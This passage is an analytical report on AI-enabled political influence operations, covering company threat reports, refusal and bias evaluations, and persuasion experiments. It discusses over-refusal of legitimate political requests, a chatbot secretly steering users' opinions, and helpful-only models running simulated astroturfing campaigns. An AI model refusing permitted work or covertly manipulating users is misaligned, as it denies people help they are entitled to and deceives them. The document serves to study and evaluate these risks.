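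*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published by OpenAI in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that would have been harder to detect from what it published. The operation ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and had an invented leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that local employees appear to have done their research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians. Much of the centre's published work seemed to be theirs rather than AI-generated.

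The evidence came mainly from office paperwork. The Russian users appeared to use ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Because these reports covered wages, hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the users probably controlled the centre (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026).

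The hidden sponsor is the clearest breach here, because no test for false content would catch an employee's honest study of Indian migrants. The operators also produced plainly false material, including forged leaked documents. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. The government denied this.

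The same OpenAI report covers an Iranian operation that used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Johnson notes that the articles often attracted few comments or reactions. OpenAI thought the activity resembled influence for hire but did not say who was responsible.

### How far does an operation spread?

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) proposed in *The Breakout Scale* for comparing them quickly. The scale does not try to measure whether an operation changed people's minds, because outsiders seldom know what its organisers wanted to achieve. In 2016, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Without knowing the agency's aim, Nimmo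 could not tell whether the rallies had succeeded.

As many as 126 million Americans could have seen the agency's posts on Facebook, but that total leaves out other platforms and doesn't show how often each person saw the posts. Nimmo instead traces a message from where someone planted it and checks whether real users, journalists or politicians spread it to new communities.

| Category | How far the message spreads | Example |
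|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM's news sites; the Malaysian platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The posts linked to Rybar |
| Four | Mainstream media | The "Manuel Godsin" articles; Iran's invented journalists |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians and other prominent people | The Social Research Center |
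| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 |

The ratings aren't always consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires a message to break out into new communities, so Category Two seems closer. Anthropic did choose Category Two for the Malaysian operation, which also used several platforms without breaking out.

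Johnson connects the Social Research Center's high rating to the fact-checks and official denials it provoked. A denial brings a false claim to new people but tells them it is false, whereas a politician's endorsement would help the claim. Operations with the same rating can therefore have very different results. Johnson also writes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks score above 1 or 2. In OpenAI's February report, three of the four influence operations scored 3 or 4, and the fourth had no rating.

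State broadcasters don't fit the scale well because they already have an audience and don't need to break out. Anthropic gave no rating to the four users who wrote for Russian state media, yet it put the Central African radio operation in Category Four. It found that material had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it. NPR reports that OpenAI similarly found that false stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts.

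An operation can also do harm without a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the rating scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but not those that can succeed without wide exposure. Anthropic gave a Category Two rating to an operation, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, that used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. In another example, some Chinese dissidents who were harassed reportedly lost followers or stopped posting, which could satisfy the harassers even if nobody else read the abuse.

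Even an accurate record of how far a message spread would not show its effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that measuring influence requires comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. Neither company's ratings include this comparison.

### What outsiders cannot check

AI companies choose which operations to publish. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel, not typical ones, so readers cannot tell from them how common influence operations are or how many its investigators miss. The companies can also have a stake in a case. OpenAI investigated an operation that spread false claims about the security of ChatGPT users' data, and found no sign that the operation had spread beyond X. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers arguments about the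 company's own industry. A company's stake in a case is a reason to want independent checks of its findings, though it does not make them wrong.

Outsiders can inspect published websites and posts, but not the prompts and account records that connect them to an organisation. Anthropic attributed an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood and United Nations investigators to officials of the United Arab Emirates with "high confidence", but readers have to take much of this on trust. Its account is also unclear about whether ghost-written testimony was delivered. The summary of trends says that speakers delivered it at the UN Human Rights Council, while the case study says Anthropic cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

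Outside researchers sometimes confirm part of a case. All Eyes on Wagner, for example, independently identified people in the Central African network. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute listed as affiliates at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. That supports the claim that the institute was deceptive, but it does not show who ran it.

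Operators can avoid this kind of monitoring by running a downloadable model on their own computers. The user who described the campaign against Takaichi claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it learned of the claim only because the user also used ChatGPT for the paperwork. If the whole operation had used local models, AI companies would have had no conversations to examine, and social media companies and outside researchers would have had to find it from the posts and the accounts that published them.

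## Do models refuse what the policies forbid, and treat political sides alike?

ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi shows that a model can recognise a covert operation from a request, but not how often models do so. To estimate that, testers send a model hundreds of prepared requests and count the good and bad answers. AI companies run most of these tests on their own models. For earlier elections, Anthropic had specialists question Claude by hand and added automated tests for broader coverage. Outsiders have published fewer tests, and many of those cover models that companies have since replaced.

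### Six hundred election requests

In April 2026, Anthropic reported testing its models on 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to obtain misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which works out to one mistake.

Half of the test's requests are legitimate, so it measures over-refusal as well as misuse. A model that refused every request would score 50%, as would one that helped with every request. To do well on both halves, a model must tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. However, Anthropic's April figures combine the two halves, so readers cannot tell whether Sonnet 4.6's errors came from helping with harmful requests or refusing legitimate ones.

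Anthropic reports the two halves separately in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The table comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. It covers models as businesses receive them, without the system prompt that Anthropic adds in its own app. The last column covers longer conversations.

| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Legitimate requests refused | Appropriate in longer conversations |
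|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0.33% | 90% (± 4) |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% (± 4) |
| Fable 5 | 99.33% | 0% | 88% (± 6) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% (± 5) |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% (± 4) |

With the system prompt, the four models available in the app made no mistakes on the single requests. When nearly every model gets a perfect score, a test can still identify a new model that is much worse, but it can't rank the good ones.

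A perfect score on 300 legitimate requests also leaves room for error, because a model that wrongly refused 1% of such requests would still answer all 300 about 5% of the time. That 1% would matter because legitimate requests far outnumber those that break the rules. In the week that Anthropic sampled before the midterms, about 5,100 in every million conversations were about elections, and about 20 broke its election rules. If Claude refused 1% of the 5,100, it would turn away about 51, more than twice the number that broke the rules.

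### When the purpose emerges gradually

Models do less well when a simulated user works towards a harmful goal over several messages. In Anthropic's April test of influence operations, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Each message may look like ordinary campaign work, so the model has to recognize the goal from the messages taken together.

The longer conversations in the table come from an election test that Anthropic introduced in July. Its twelve scenarios include a user who wants to package fabricated election claims as viral content and another who wants to clone the voices of elected officials. Anthropic runs each scenario ten times, for a total of 120 conversations, varying their length and the character of the simulated user. A score of 91% means the model failed in about eleven of them. The margins of error overlap, so the results do not show that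 any of the five models is better than another.

Testers also learn less from ten runs of one scenario than from ten different scenarios. A model that failed one scenario every time and passed the other eleven would score 92%, and a model that failed occasionally in all twelve could get the same score. The first would be a much bigger problem, because anyone who wanted the kind of help requested in that scenario could nearly always get it. Anthropic does not break the scores down by scenario.

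The app's system prompt did not clearly help either. With it, Opus 4.8 went from 90% to 93% and Sonnet 5 from 91% to 87%, both within the margins of error. By contrast, in the child safety tests, where Anthropic had added instructions for specific weaknesses, Opus 5 went from 86% to 99%. Newer models are not always safer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations. It also scored slightly lower on the election tests, though within the margin of error.

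An "appropriate" response can be a corrected answer that serves the user better than a refusal. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked Sonnet 5 for a message encouraging people to register to vote. One line implied that it might already be too late to register. Sonnet 5 wrote the message but changed the line, explaining that the original wording would discourage the voters the user wanted to reach.

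In a more debatable case, a user asked Opus 5 for tweets reacting to a debate, written as if by a set of fictional people. The model declined because the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing, and Anthropic counts this as an improvement on Opus 4.8. But a satirist or a teacher preparing a lesson on fake accounts could send the same request. All twelve scenarios in the July test involve possible violations, with no legitimate long conversations to match them, so a model could raise its score just by refusing more often. The simpler test avoids this problem by including 300 legitimate requests.

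### Whole campaigns run by a model

Models that act as agents could also "collapse the costs" of deceptive campaigns, according to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026). Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting.

The model works in a simulated social media environment. In one scenario it is told to depress turnout for a candidate through astroturfing, and in the other to inflame divisions between groups in a country. Anthropic tests the finished model to see whether it complies, and a "helpful-only" version, with reduced safety training, to see how capable the model would be if it did comply.

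Finished models refused nearly every task in April, and in June Anthropic reported that they refused "essentially from the first turn". The helpful-only versions were improving. In the June test, Anthropic scored each campaign against 70 criteria, such as whether the model changed its posts based on engagement. Sonnet 4.6 met 42% of them in the turnout scenario and 34% in the other scenario. Opus 4.8, a later and larger model, met 73% and 55%.

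Anthropic made the test harder in July. The model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could open accounts, and the operator could change the campaign's aim halfway through. The helpful-only Opus 5 had median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 on a new scale. Anthropic judged that it would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. This may well be right, since a simulation leaves out much of what makes real operations difficult, but Anthropic does not say what score would change its mind. According to Anthropic, the helpful-only Opus 5.5 then did better than Opus 5.

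The refusals are reassuring only for requests that state the campaign's purpose, as both scenarios do. Real customers rarely state it. Claude helped the operations in Anthropic's September threat report a great deal, mostly with translation, rewriting and software, and few of those tasks would have looked like part of a campaign.

Anthropic's figures on real use measure how often people make forbidden requests, but not how many of those requests Claude refused. After the midterms, Anthropic concluded that misuse had "remained rare", as its October sample had suggested.

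### What outsiders found about refusals

The largest outside test of election disinformation comes from the Alan Turing Institute in London. Angus Williams and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, DisElect, of 2,200 malicious requests set in British politics and 50 harmless ones, and tested 13 models on it. Most of the models broadly complied with the malicious requests. The few that refused them also refused harmless requests about elections, which suggests that they were reacting to the subject rather than the harm. They were also more likely to refuse requests for a right-wing perspective.

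Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so its results don't show how Claude or ChatGPT behaves in December 2026. On Anthropic's own test, Opus 5 declined all the harmful election requests and almost none of the legitimate ones, so by that measure the fault that Williams and colleagues found has nearly disappeared. But the two tests use different requests, and DisElect had the advantage of testing models from many developers on the same ones.

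For a 2024 review, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama of the think tank The Future of Free Speech tested six chatbots on contested opinions instead of disinformation. They sent 140 requests for controversial but lawful posts, and the chatbots refused more than 40% of them. All six declined to write a post against transgender women competing in women's sport, while most agreed to write one in favour. The chatbots refused less often when the think tank repeated the test in 2025.

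*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) tests whether models attempt persuasion, regardless of whether the attempt would work. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, one model is assigned to persuade a second, which plays a member of the public, over several turns. A third model judges whether the first made an attempt. The topics range from disputed political issues and conspiracy theories to subjects that nearly everyone considers harmful.

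Many of the models, both downloadable and closed, often argued for harmful positions, including incitement and radicalisation, even though they always refused direct requests for help with the same subjects. These models are also from an earlier generation, but the result still matters for interpreting the newer tests because it shows that a model's refusal rate depends heavily on the form of the request. A company that tests only direct requests will probably overestimate how reliably its model refuses.

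The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. A test of refusals can miss both faults. Asking where to vote is a legitimate request, so a model can pass the test by answering, even if it gives the wrong polling place.

### How a matched pair works

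A recommendation for one candidate raises the question of whether the model would have treated the opponent in the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a method for testing this with pairs of requests that differ only in their political side. For example, a tester could send these two requests in separate conversations:

- Write a persuasive essay arguing that the country should admit fewer immigrants.
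- Write a persuasive essay arguing that the country should admit more immigrants.

A grading model then compares the two essays, without having to decide how many immigrants a country should admit. If both are 600 words long and make a committed case, the pair passes. It fails if only the first essay opens with a warning that many experts disagree, or if one side gets a full essay and the other gets a few cautious sentences.

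Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs, made from 150 topics and nine types of task. A Claude model grades each pair for even-handedness and records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Refusals must be recorded separately because a model that refused both requests in a pair would have treated the two sides alike.

In the first comparison, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%), and about the same as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, mostly on requests for persuasive writing, where the older model had more often treated one side more fully or added disclaimers to only one essay. By October, the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku had all reached 99%. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because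 Anthropic has updated the test over this period.

Anthropic reports that, in the same test, Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the requests in the political pairs, the lowest rate of the three models compared. In Anthropic's app, the model refused none of the 300 legitimate election requests. People who ask for a contested argument therefore seem more likely to be refused than people who ask for a campaign flyer. A company that published only the election result would give the impression that over-refusal had ended.

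### OpenAI's five faults

OpenAI published its own test in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each of five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
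- amplifying the user's political slant
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

Anthropic measures bias by comparing a pair of answers with each other, while OpenAI compares each answer with its idea of a good one. A chatbot whose answers were equally contemptuous of supporters and opponents of immigration would do well on Anthropic's measure and badly on OpenAI's.

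OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier ones. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones, where strongly liberal wording reduced their objectivity more than strongly conservative wording did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers answers on all topics, not only politics. If about 6% of ChatGPT conversations touched on politics, roughly the share Anthropic found for Claude in the United States, the rate among political answers could be as high as 0.17%. This is still low, but both numbers depend on OpenAI's own definition of bias and its grading model.

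### Differences by party, country and language

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and judge which way the answers leaned. Overall, respondents saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning, and the Democrats among them tended to agree. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models.

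The study measured how slanted the answers seemed to readers, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who has the facts wrong. But readers' mistakes are a weak explanation for the perceived slant when supporters of the favoured party see it too.

*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) reports a small October 2026 test of current models. AI software runs The Stochastic Parrot's website, so the test deserves less trust than research by named people. The site noted that the Anthropic pages it checked gave no number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for the 99% result. It then tested two of the same Claude models on 36 prompt pairs of its own.

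Two graders from outside Anthropic, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 36 and 35 of the 36 pairs, and Haiku 5.5 on 34 and 35. These results are compatible with an even-handedness rate of 99%, but also with a much lower one, because 36 pairs are too few to distinguish a model that treats the sides differently once in a hundred times from one that does so once in fifteen.

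The Stochastic Parrot found clearer signs of unequal treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The site asked the model to write an email to a neighbour, making the request ten times for each party. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If it treated the two versions alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. One pair of requests cannot establish a general bias, but none of OpenAI's rules justifies treating these two differently. OpenAI could defend refusing both under its rule against targeted persuasion, or writing both.

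The companies' tests mostly concern American politics in English. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) had 17 models describe more than 4,000 political figures in English and Chinese, and rated how favourable the descriptions were. The same model often described people differently in the two languages. Models from Western companies also described people differently from other models, even in English. A model that treats Republicans and Democrats alike may still lean towards one country's view of the world.

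The widest gaps concern China. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also refused more than the American ones when asked in English, which suggests that the refusals do not come only from censored Chinese text in the training data. An obvious alternative explanation is that Chinese rules require models to refuse certain political questions.

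Refusal rates do not count answers that comply but mislead. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the United States Department of Commerce, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The centre ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek on its own servers, so at least some of the slant came from the models themselves, not from a filter on the Chinese app. An American agency has an interest in this result, and its list of misleading narratives reflects its own judgement. But Pan and Xu's results, which do not depend on that list, point in the same direction.

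### Who writes the answer key?

A company that tests its own model usually chooses the requests, decides which answers are right and supplies the grader. A high score then shows that the model behaves as the company intends, but not whether the company intends the right thing.

In one of Anthropic's twelve election scenarios from July, for example, the model was supposed to recognise psychographic voter targeting (choosing messages to suit voters' personalities and attitudes) as a potential violation. Anthropic dropped its rule against personalised targeting in November, so a campaign that obtained its data properly can probably now request such targeting. A model that refused this campaign would have earned credit in July, but the same refusal would be over-refusal in December.

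Measuring even-handedness has a similar problem. Suppose a pair of prompts asks for one essay arguing that the measles vaccine causes autism and another arguing that it does not. A model that made an equally strong case for both would score well, although Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns against false balance and the company's usage policy forbids misleading health claims. Anthropic can avoid this conflict by leaving such topics out of the test. But then somebody has to decide which questions are open enough to include, and people will disagree about whether climate policy or voter fraud qualifies.

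The measure of opposing views also involves a judgement, because Anthropic treats a higher figure as better. In Anthropic's app, Opus 5 acknowledged the other side in 75.8% of answers, compared with 59.5% for Opus 4.8. Someone who wants to understand a dispute would probably prefer the higher figure, but a student who needs a one-sided speech for a debate might not. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an explicit request for one side is a good reason to leave the other out.

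Companies also have an incentive to choose political bias tests on which their models score well, even if every employee is honest. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic highlighted its neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". American agencies can now ask sellers for the results of such tests, so a good score may help win contracts.

The best reply is that outsiders can check the work. Anthropic has published its method and dataset for testing even-handedness so that others can repeat or change the test. A sceptic can run the same pairs with a different grader to see whether Claude is lenient towards its own answers. They can also substitute their own definition of even-handedness and see how much the scores change.

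Publishing test data has limits, though. Rerunning the same pairs can expose a careless grader, but it still relies on the original choice of topics. Developers can also train on a public dataset, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then be a poor guide to how a model handles new questions. Anthropic's offer covers the political pairs, but the company did not say in April that it had published the 600 election requests, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 300 "harmful" ones include something an honest campaigner might need.

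The tests also concentrate on well-known disputes, while voters seem to want the most help with contests they know little about. Anthropic found in October that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations. After the election, it reported that such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. A matched pair is easy to write for Republicans and Democrats but much harder for two county court candidates who have no party label and hardly any public record. In a race like that, a slightly slanted answer from the model might be the only advice a voter gets.

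Anthropic said in April that the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech were helping it examine how its models handle free expression and politics. The review would be most useful if these outside groups labelled the requests themselves before seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic could then use the labels they agreed on as an independent standard for checking those answers, and learn from their disagreements which requests have no neutral answer.

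## Do the policies cover the kinds of writing that change minds?

A model that passed every test in the previous section could still change many people's political opinions without breaking a rule. The companies' policies restrict messages that mislead people or hide their source, and OpenAI also restricts campaign messages by scale and targeting. In persuasion experiments, the features of a message that change opinions most are often ones the policies don't restrict.

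### From articles to conversations

Early experiments tested written articles. Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write new ones making the same points. Jose and colleagues report that 43.5% of people in the study who read GPT-3's propaganda agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of a control group. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, but it could already write persuasive propaganda.

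By 2025 researchers were testing persuasion through conversation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

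People who initially opposed the model's candidate moved more. Likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was much bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a preference scale will probably still vote the same way.

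### What makes a model persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the features that might explain such effects. The study involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

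| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 for GPT-4o, 3.6 for GPT-4.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Telling the model to use facts worked best of the eight instructions the researchers tried. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences. Each additional checkable claim a model made was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

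When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

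### Would a ban on falsehood weaken persuasion?

A ban on misleading information would apply to many of those claims, but removing them might not make a model much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it persuaded people no better than the same model given the ordinary instruction about facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that, across all the conditions in the study, more inaccurate claims did not go with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

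A propagandist could therefore replace the false claims with true ones and lose little persuasive power. The ban is still worth having because it protects people from believing false things. But it would mainly make persuasion more honest, and arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as AIhub quotes Rand saying. Ross found this problem in the Bayer advertisement.

### Hidden and open persuasion

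OpenAI and Anthropic restrict concealment more clearly than omission. Yet in the best direct comparison, open persuasion worked about ten times better than a hidden attempt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for the next eight:

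- One group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot throughout.
- The remaining group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The one-point estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

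Rules against concealment can still be worthwhile despite this result. The chatbot concealed its aim, whereas LKM's news sites concealed who ran them, and a false source may have a different effect. The chatbot also had to keep its arguments short to hide its aim. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People also have an interest in knowing who is trying to influence them, even if the attempt fails.

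### How much does targeting add?

Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of using personal information, including giving the model people's own explanations of their views and training it on data about their age, gender and party. None increased persuasion by more than one point. This small gain is awkward for OpenAI, because its Model Spec treats a message written for a named group as manipulation.

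However, the experimenters chose the issue before the conversation began. A real campaign also uses data to decide which issue to raise with whom. This experiment did not test that choice, which the candidate for governor makes when writing to tenants about rent and to drivers about roads. Velez and colleagues mention an earlier study in which messages chosen at random moved opinions on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly moved opinions on an immigration policy. Targeting may therefore matter more for some subjects than the average suggests.

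### Volume and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but the models still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more. The models also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

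The researchers then limited the models to human length and speed. A model normally answered with about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the average number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Because both limits applied at once, the result does not show whether length or speed matters more.

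Neither company's policy limits how many claims a model may make in a conversation. OpenAI's rule on scale covers how widely a campaign distributes its messages, so it would stop 5,000 short emails but not one volunteer asking ChatGPT for the longest possible case for a candidate. OpenAI's ban on public campaign chatbots fits the evidence better, because such a chatbot would make many claims quickly in conversation. Anthropic would allow the chatbot if it were accurate and disclosed that it was an AI.

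Supporters of Anthropic's approach can argue that free politics requires it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that people know and accept that candidates try to persuade them, and that debates exist for this purpose. A well-informed chatbot may also help a small charity argue against a rich opponent. If a company limited truthful, openly sponsored arguments because they worked too well, it would be deciding how effectively citizens may make their case.

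Critics reply that nobody can properly examine 37 claims during a short chat. The debater study gives them some support. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

The critics are right that volume and speed change the result, but this does not prove that the models bypass people's judgement, because someone who weighs evidence carefully should also respond to more of it. If people had accepted the claims without thinking, the effect might have faded faster than the effect of talking to a person, but the researchers found no sign of this when they contacted participants again after five to ten months. The stronger objection to volume is that people cannot check what they hear. A company could reduce that problem by requiring a campaign chatbot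 to give sources and the main opposing argument.

### Persuading people to act

Facts matter less when a campaign wants people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

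The instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the least effective of eight at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could combine all the others. The other strategies included appealing to emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one. Across models and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did.

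A company that checks a campaign's claims will miss much of what gets supporters to act, because helping someone plan when to sign a petition requires no false claims. Election officials use similar methods to encourage voting. Some definitions of propaganda still include this kind of help. Ellul, for example, thought modern propaganda aimed at action more than opinion.

### What propagandists do in practice

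Interviews with people who make or monitor political content also suggest that propaganda involves more than deception. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on 55 interviews, totalling 64 hours, with 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. The interviewees in both places included fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who monitor manipulation. Those in India also included political consultants, influencers and advertisers who make political content.

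Many of the people monitoring content had expected deepfakes that attacked candidates, but saw relatively few. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive. They often made their use of AI obvious because this lowered their reputational and legal risks. Some added labels or watermarks, but more often the giveaway was a cartoonish or unnaturally perfect look. Many of the pictures also praised a candidate instead of attacking one.

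A flattering cartoon of a party leader can be propaganda in Bernays's sense, but a rule against passing off AI content as real does not cover it. Viewers already know that AI made the cartoon, so a label adds no information.

In Taiwan, interviewees saw deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain political messages appeared online. AI can reword the same message many times so the copies look like independent posts. Daepp and colleagues also found that AI helped people work in several languages and avoid detection. Company policies cover these tactics better than they cover the Indian cartoons, because rules against fake personas and networks apply even when every post is true.

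The study cannot show how common each practice is, because the researchers chose participants for their expertise and through personal referrals. Indian creators also had reasons to describe their own work as harmless, and in Taiwan, the evidence about propagandists' motives came from the people trying to stop them.

### A short warning

A company that allows open persuasion could still warn people about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a paragraph telling people that models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%.

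In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political topics. Some participants in the second also learned which side it would take, but this made no clear difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

The wording of a disclosure may therefore matter a lot. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not that a campaign has instructed them to change users' minds. A campaign chatbot could easily carry both notices.

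A warning could weaken a sound argument as much as a misleading one, and the experiments did not test whether it helped people tell the two apart. They also did not show whether a warning would keep working after people had seen it many times.

### Do the effects carry over to real campaigns?

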